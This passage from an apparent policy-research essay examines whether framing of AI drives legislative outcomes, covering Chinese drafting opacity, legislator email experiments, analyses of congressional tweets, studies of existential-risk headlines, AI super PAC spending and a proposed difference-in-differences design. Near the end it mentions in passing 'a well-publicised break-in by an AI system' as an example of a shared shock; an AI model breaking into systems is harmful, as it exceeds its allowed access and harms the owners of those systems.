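The two versions of the 2023 measures show what changed between April and July, but not which alternatives officials had rejected before April. The Cyberspace Administration did not publish the comments it received or a comparison of options like the European Commission's. For the Cybersecurity Law, a spokesperson announced that the legislature had received 162 public opinions on the draft, but the number doesn't show what people asked for. NPC Observer's *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals* also reports that several key records of the legislature's December 2025 session were still unavailable well afterwards.

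Researchers often use scholars' proposals to fill the gap. These proposals show that someone had thought of an option, but Chinese legal scholars often advise the government and have good reason to propose what officials might accept. Scholars who favor other options may not be able to publish them. The deputies' 2025 proposal is public only as a newspaper summary, so researchers can't see any demands the editors left out.

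This makes missing options much harder to interpret in China than in the EU. The European Commission listed a complete ban on live facial recognition in public places among the alternatives it rejected, so critics can check its reasons. If no such ban appears in Chinese drafts or scholars' proposals, officials may never have thought of police cameras as a problem, or they may have considered a ban and rejected it. Scholars may also have left it out because they expected officials to reject it.

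Scholars did propose permits for developing risky AI. The 2023 measures don't include them, but the comprehensive law could. Officials have not published a draft of it.

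## Do frames cause the outcomes? Experiments, time series and rival explanations

Even when governments publish their drafts, the record shows only what officials did, while the claim that framing caused a policy also depends on what they would have done if they had thought about AI differently. To support that claim, a researcher has to show that officials adopted the frame before they drafted the option, that the set of options then changed, and that it would not have changed without the frame.

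Legislative histories can often show the order of events and how the options changed. They rarely show what would have happened without the frame, because too much else changes at the same time. In Britain in 2023, for example, ministers' new concern about extreme risks coincided with the success of ChatGPT and with lobbying by three AI companies. Experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning which frame each participant sees.

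### Emails to 7,300 legislative offices

In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) tested framing on politicians. In late 2021 they worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices, and randomly assigned each office one of six messages. Some messages told a story, such as the growing rivalry between the United States and China, or the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams because of facial recognition. Others offered expert information with fact sheets. The control messages gave only some background on the think tank and a link to its website. Each type came in two versions, one emphasising economic and technological competition and the other AI's social and ethical effects.

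All the emails invited legislators to a webinar that December. Schiff and Schiff counted an office as engaged if somebody clicked on the material, or registered for or attended the webinar. Compared with the control messages, expert information increased engagement by 28 per cent and narratives by 34 per cent. These are relative increases, so if 100 in every 1,000 offices had engaged with the control message, about 128 would have engaged with the expert information and 134 with a narrative.

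The ethical and economic versions did equally well. Schiff and Schiff add in their summary for a London School of Economics blog that this was true regardless of party. Well-resourced legislatures engaged more, as did those in states with less experience of AI policy.

These results make it less likely that politicians ignore ethical remedies because the subject bores them. But they suggest that choosing between these two frames makes little difference to whether a legislator pays attention. Every email used one frame or the other, so the experiment can't show how legislators would have responded to an email with no frame. None of the emails warned of a catastrophe, and the experiment took place a year before ChatGPT was released.

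Engagement with an email is also weak evidence of support for an option. Clicking takes little effort, and the person clicking may be an assistant, or a legislator looking for arguments against regulation. In Kingdon's terms, the experiment measured interest in a problem, not which alternatives officials would consider. Interest and support can even move in opposite directions. *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire* (Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues, 2021) found that narrative messages can undermine state legislators' support for early childcare policies.

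### What Congress picked up from the public

If voters' concerns determine how politicians describe AI, public attention to a frame should rise before political attention does. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, looked for this pattern in 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 New York Times articles, all from January 2017 to December 2019. Schiff used keyword lists to identify innovation, ethics and competition frames, and a message could count under more than one.

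Attention to AI is similar from one week to the next, and two series that are both rising will seem related even if neither affects the other. Schiff therefore used autoregressive integrated moving average (ARIMA) models, which account for trends and for shocks that carry over from earlier weeks. The table shows how many extra congressional tweets accompanied a rise of one standard deviation in public tweets on the same subject in the same week. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this far from zero if there were no relationship.

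| Subject | Usual congressional tweets per week | Extra tweets | Increase | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in general | 6.66 | 1.49 | 22.4% | 0.003 |
| Innovation | 2.28 | 0.46 | 20.2% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 1.98 | 0.26 | 13.1% | 0.149 |
| Competition | 0.81 | 0.03 | 3.7% | 0.733 |

A relationship within a single week can't show who moved first. Schiff also fitted a vector autoregression, which predicts each group's attention from the previous two weeks of all three groups. With C for Congress, P for the public, M for the newspaper and e for whatever the model can't predict, the equation for Congress is roughly:

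C(t) = a + b₁C(t−1) + b₂C(t−2) + c₁P(t−1) + c₂P(t−2) + d₁M(t−1) + d₂M(t−2) + e(t)

If public attention leads congressional attention, data on earlier public attention should improve predictions of congressional attention. They did for AI in general and for innovation, but not for ethics or competition. Public attention accounted for about 9 to 10 per cent of the variation in Congress's overall attention to AI, while Congress had no such influence on the public.

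The result for ethics is easy to overstate. Members of Congress sent only about two tweets a week on it, so the study could have missed a moderate effect, and the estimates for ethics and innovation are not far apart. The "public" in the study was people who used the #AI hashtag, who were probably keener on the technology than most voters.

More surprisingly, the share of Congress's AI tweets about ethics grew from almost zero to about half in three years, while the share of public tweets about ethics rose only from 5 or 6 per cent to 8. Members must have picked up much of their interest in ethics from sources other than the public, perhaps researchers, advocacy groups or their own staff. Schiff warns against treating any of these relationships as strictly causal, because the models leave out events that could have prompted the public and Congress to tweet, one after the other. Tweets are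 also weak evidence of which governance options members consider, since a member can tweet about bias without drafting an audit requirement.

### Whether warnings of extinction crowd out other harms

Critics of the catastrophic-risk frame often argue that it distracts people from harms AI already causes. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about existential risks, immediate risks or benefits of AI, while a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

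The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. In the second experiment, people who had read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the number of hypotheses, the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. In the third and largest experiment, the rating was 0.11 points higher, statistically indistinguishable from no effect.

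In all groups, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) similarly found, in message tests with 1,063 people, that concern rises when campaigners talk about nearby harms such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. The researchers work for organisations that want to mobilise the public, so they have a practical interest in the answer.

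The experiments are good evidence that headlines about another AI problem don't make people stop worrying about bias. But legislatures have limited time for hearings, so they could neglect one problem even if the public cares about both. Britain's AI Security Institute, for instance, dropped bias from its priorities in 2025, although it did so on a minister's instructions and not because the public had lost interest.

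Researchers could test for crowding out by counting the hours committees spend on each problem. The number of hours matters more than the share of hearing time. Suppose a committee holds ten hours of AI hearings one year and spends two of them on discrimination, then holds twenty hours the next year and again spends two on discrimination. Discrimination's share has halved, but the committee is spending as much time on it as before. If the two hours fell to one while hearings on catastrophe multiplied, that would be evidence of crowding out, though researchers would still have to rule out that a new chair with different interests caused the change.

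### Lobbying and campaign money

The most common alternative to a framing explanation is that companies pay for the policies they want. AI super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections, spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats in the 2026 cycle (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). One of the two main networks, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and one national rulebook. Its donors include Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The other, Public First, has significant backing from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards.

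The networks got surprisingly little for their money. Their largest fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act who ran in a Democratic primary for Congress. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculates that the networks spent $21.3 million on him, out of $50.7 million in all the primaries. Stan's figures suggest that Bores's supporters outspent the opposing network by almost two to one. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) cautions against treating the result as a simple victory for industry money. In the general election, groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who also lost.

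An article on the website of the Office of Rep. Lieu reports that 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future backed won their primaries. But a committee that supports likely winners will have a good record even if its money makes no difference. Sledge found that only 5 per cent of the networks' direct spending went to contested general-election races.

Election results are a poor measure of influence because companies can also change a law while officials are writing it. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than €35 million trying to influence EU technology rules in 2025, according to *Innovation or irrelevance*, a report by SOMO, a research group that campaigns against corporate power. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that the AI Act gives companies a substantial role in shaping its technical standards and code of practice. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives the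 standard explanation, which is that a few rich firms with a lot at stake can organise more easily than a large public in which each person has little at stake.

In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined whether companies overwhelm regulators with technical material, using 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups. Universities, governments and civil society organisations cited significantly more research and law. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little sign of companies capturing regulators through public comments alone. The study doesn't rule out influence through private meetings or show which comments officials acted on. Tran and colleagues cite a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds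 of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

Money therefore seems to explain why particular duties are removed better than it explains who wins elections or which problems legislators choose. In California, for example, Wiener weakened SB 1047 partly in response to Anthropic but still described the problem as catastrophic risk.

### Legal powers, parties and events

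Legal limits strongly affect which instrument a government uses first, as with Biden's reporting duty and Trump's export controls. In the EU, they also affect how officials describe discrimination. But legal limits can't explain why American states with much the same authority wrote laws about different problems.

Party competition explains Trump's repeal of Biden's order and probably many of the changes still to come in the new Congress. Jacobson and colleagues found that Republican state legislators were about 31 percentage points less likely than Democrats to support building up government expertise in AI. Republicans also ranked private companies a full standard deviation higher as sources of advice on AI policy. This makes party hard to separate from framing, because legislators who listen to different people will hear different descriptions of the problem. However, Jacobson and colleagues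 also cite research in which one party's control of a state's government did not explain whether the state adopted AI laws, although the party affiliation of individual legislators became increasingly important.

Events are the strongest rival explanation for what happened in 2026. American officials moved to restrict models within weeks of seeing what Mythos could do, before Congress had agreed on a description of the danger. Voters also had concerns of their own that did not depend on arguments about superintelligence. Stan reports that they rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in November. People who live near a proposed site can notice the building work and worry about their electricity bills.

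People may still need someone to explain why an event is relevant. During Idaho's debate on pretrial software, a witness from the American Civil Liberties Union described a 2017 lawsuit over the state's use of algorithms in Medicaid decisions. The lawsuit had nothing to do with bail, but the witness presented it and the pretrial software as examples of government relying on algorithms. Legislators who had opposed the bill then became more interested.

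Each of these explanations leads to different expectations from framing, which makes it possible to tell them apart in at least some cases.

| Explanation | What it would lead us to expect | What framing would lead us to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying and money | Legislators drop an option after companies oppose it, but describe the problem as before | Legislators with no ties to AI companies also drop it after adopting a frame that it doesn't fit |
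| Legal and institutional limits | Officials discuss the option and say that they lack the power | Officials who have the power never raise the option, or call it irrelevant |
| Party competition | Members support their party's options whichever frame they use | Members of the same party propose different options if they use different frames |
| New capabilities and incidents | Legislatures facing the same incident consider similar options | They interpret the incident differently and consider different options |

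More than one explanation can be true of the same bill. For example, an incident might put AI on a committee's agenda, a frame might influence which remedies its members draft, and lobbying might determine which of those remedies survive.

### Frames as cover for interests

Companies and politicians sometimes adopt a frame because it helps them get something they already want. SOMO accuses the large technology companies of doing this by presenting the EU with a choice between "innovation" and "irrelevance". A safety frame can serve the same purpose. Tran and colleagues cite an argument by Yew and Judge that technical claims about AI safety can redirect oversight towards voluntary standards that favour AI firms.

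In the Idaho case, the American Bail Coalition, whose members' business the software threatened, helped draft and amend the bill. Its director, Jeff Clayton, told legislators that "transparency is the heart and most important piece of this bill", whether or not anyone could solve the problem of racial bias. The state's association of criminal defence lawyers called the bill a "solution in search of a problem" and argued that it would obstruct bail reform.

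Clayton's motive explains why the industry promoted transparency, but not why every legislator eventually voted for the bill. Most of them presumably had no stake in the bail business, so the argument about hidden software may have persuaded them. They may also have voted for the bill because an amendment had removed the requirement to prove that the software was free of bias, which would have been hard to do. A frame can therefore influence other people even if its sponsor uses it only to hide self-interest. To measure that influence, a researcher has to study the legislators who had nothing to gain and separate the effect of the new argument from the effect of the amendment.

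### A study that could tell these explanations apart

A feasible study would cover about a dozen US state legislatures from 2023 to 2026. They operate under the same federal law and learn of major incidents at about the same time, but differ in party control and local industry. Researchers would first compile a fixed list of options, such as licensing, audits, liability, appeals and bans, from laws elsewhere and outsiders' proposals. They would then record the furthest stage each option reached in each legislature and session, from absent to enacted.

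The study would have to include failed bills and successive drafts, because a sample of enacted laws, like the one Jacobson and colleagues used, would miss most of the options a frame helped exclude.

Software could do much of the searching. Tran and colleagues used a language model to extract citations from comments and compared the results with documents they had labelled by hand. The model missed between 10 and 19 per cent of the citations, depending on their form. Errors of that size would be more serious in a study of missing options, because an option the software overlooked would look the same as one nobody had drafted. People should therefore check every option the software marks as absent.

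To avoid circular reasoning, a separate team would record when each frame appeared without seeing the bills, using hearings, newsletters and social media posts from before each bill's introduction. The team could start with Schiff's keyword lists for innovation, ethics and competition, but would need to add one for catastrophic risk, which Schiff did not measure, and check by hand that the keywords are used in the intended sense.

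The main analysis would compare legislatures where a frame became more common with similar ones where it did not. Suppose the catastrophic-risk frame spreads in legislature A but not in B. Of ten options that fit the frame, the number drafted rises from two before the change to six after it in A, and from two to four in B. The frame's apparent effect is (6 − 2) − (4 − 2), or two options. This calculation, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that influenced both legislatures equally, such as a well-publicised break-in by an AI system.

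A might have become more interested in AI generally. The researchers could check this by repeating the calculation for ten options that don't fit the frame, such as appeals for rejected job applicants. If A went from three to four of these while B stayed at three, the general rise in interest would account for one option, leaving one attributable to the frame. They would also compare the dates of company donations, lobbying, elections and local incidents, any of which might have affected only A.

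Legislatures are not fully independent of each other. Colorado and Connecticut considered twin bills in 2024 because their sponsors had worked together, so counting the bills as separate results would exaggerate the evidence. Researchers should flag copied text and decide in advance how long to wait for a frame to have an effect, perhaps two legislative sessions.

An experiment could then test the frame on its own. On a Niskanen Center podcast, the political scientist Adam Zelizer describes briefing about 75 legislators in a southern state on real bills. He prepared briefings on 16 bills and randomly chose four for each legislator, to see how the information changed their positions. An AI version could give every legislator the same facts about a licensing bill but randomly present it as protection from catastrophe, protection from discrimination or a way to build trust in American products.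 The researchers would record who co-sponsored the bill and, more importantly, which amendments each legislator asked for. With only 75 people, an experiment could detect only large effects, so the AI version would probably have to run in several states.
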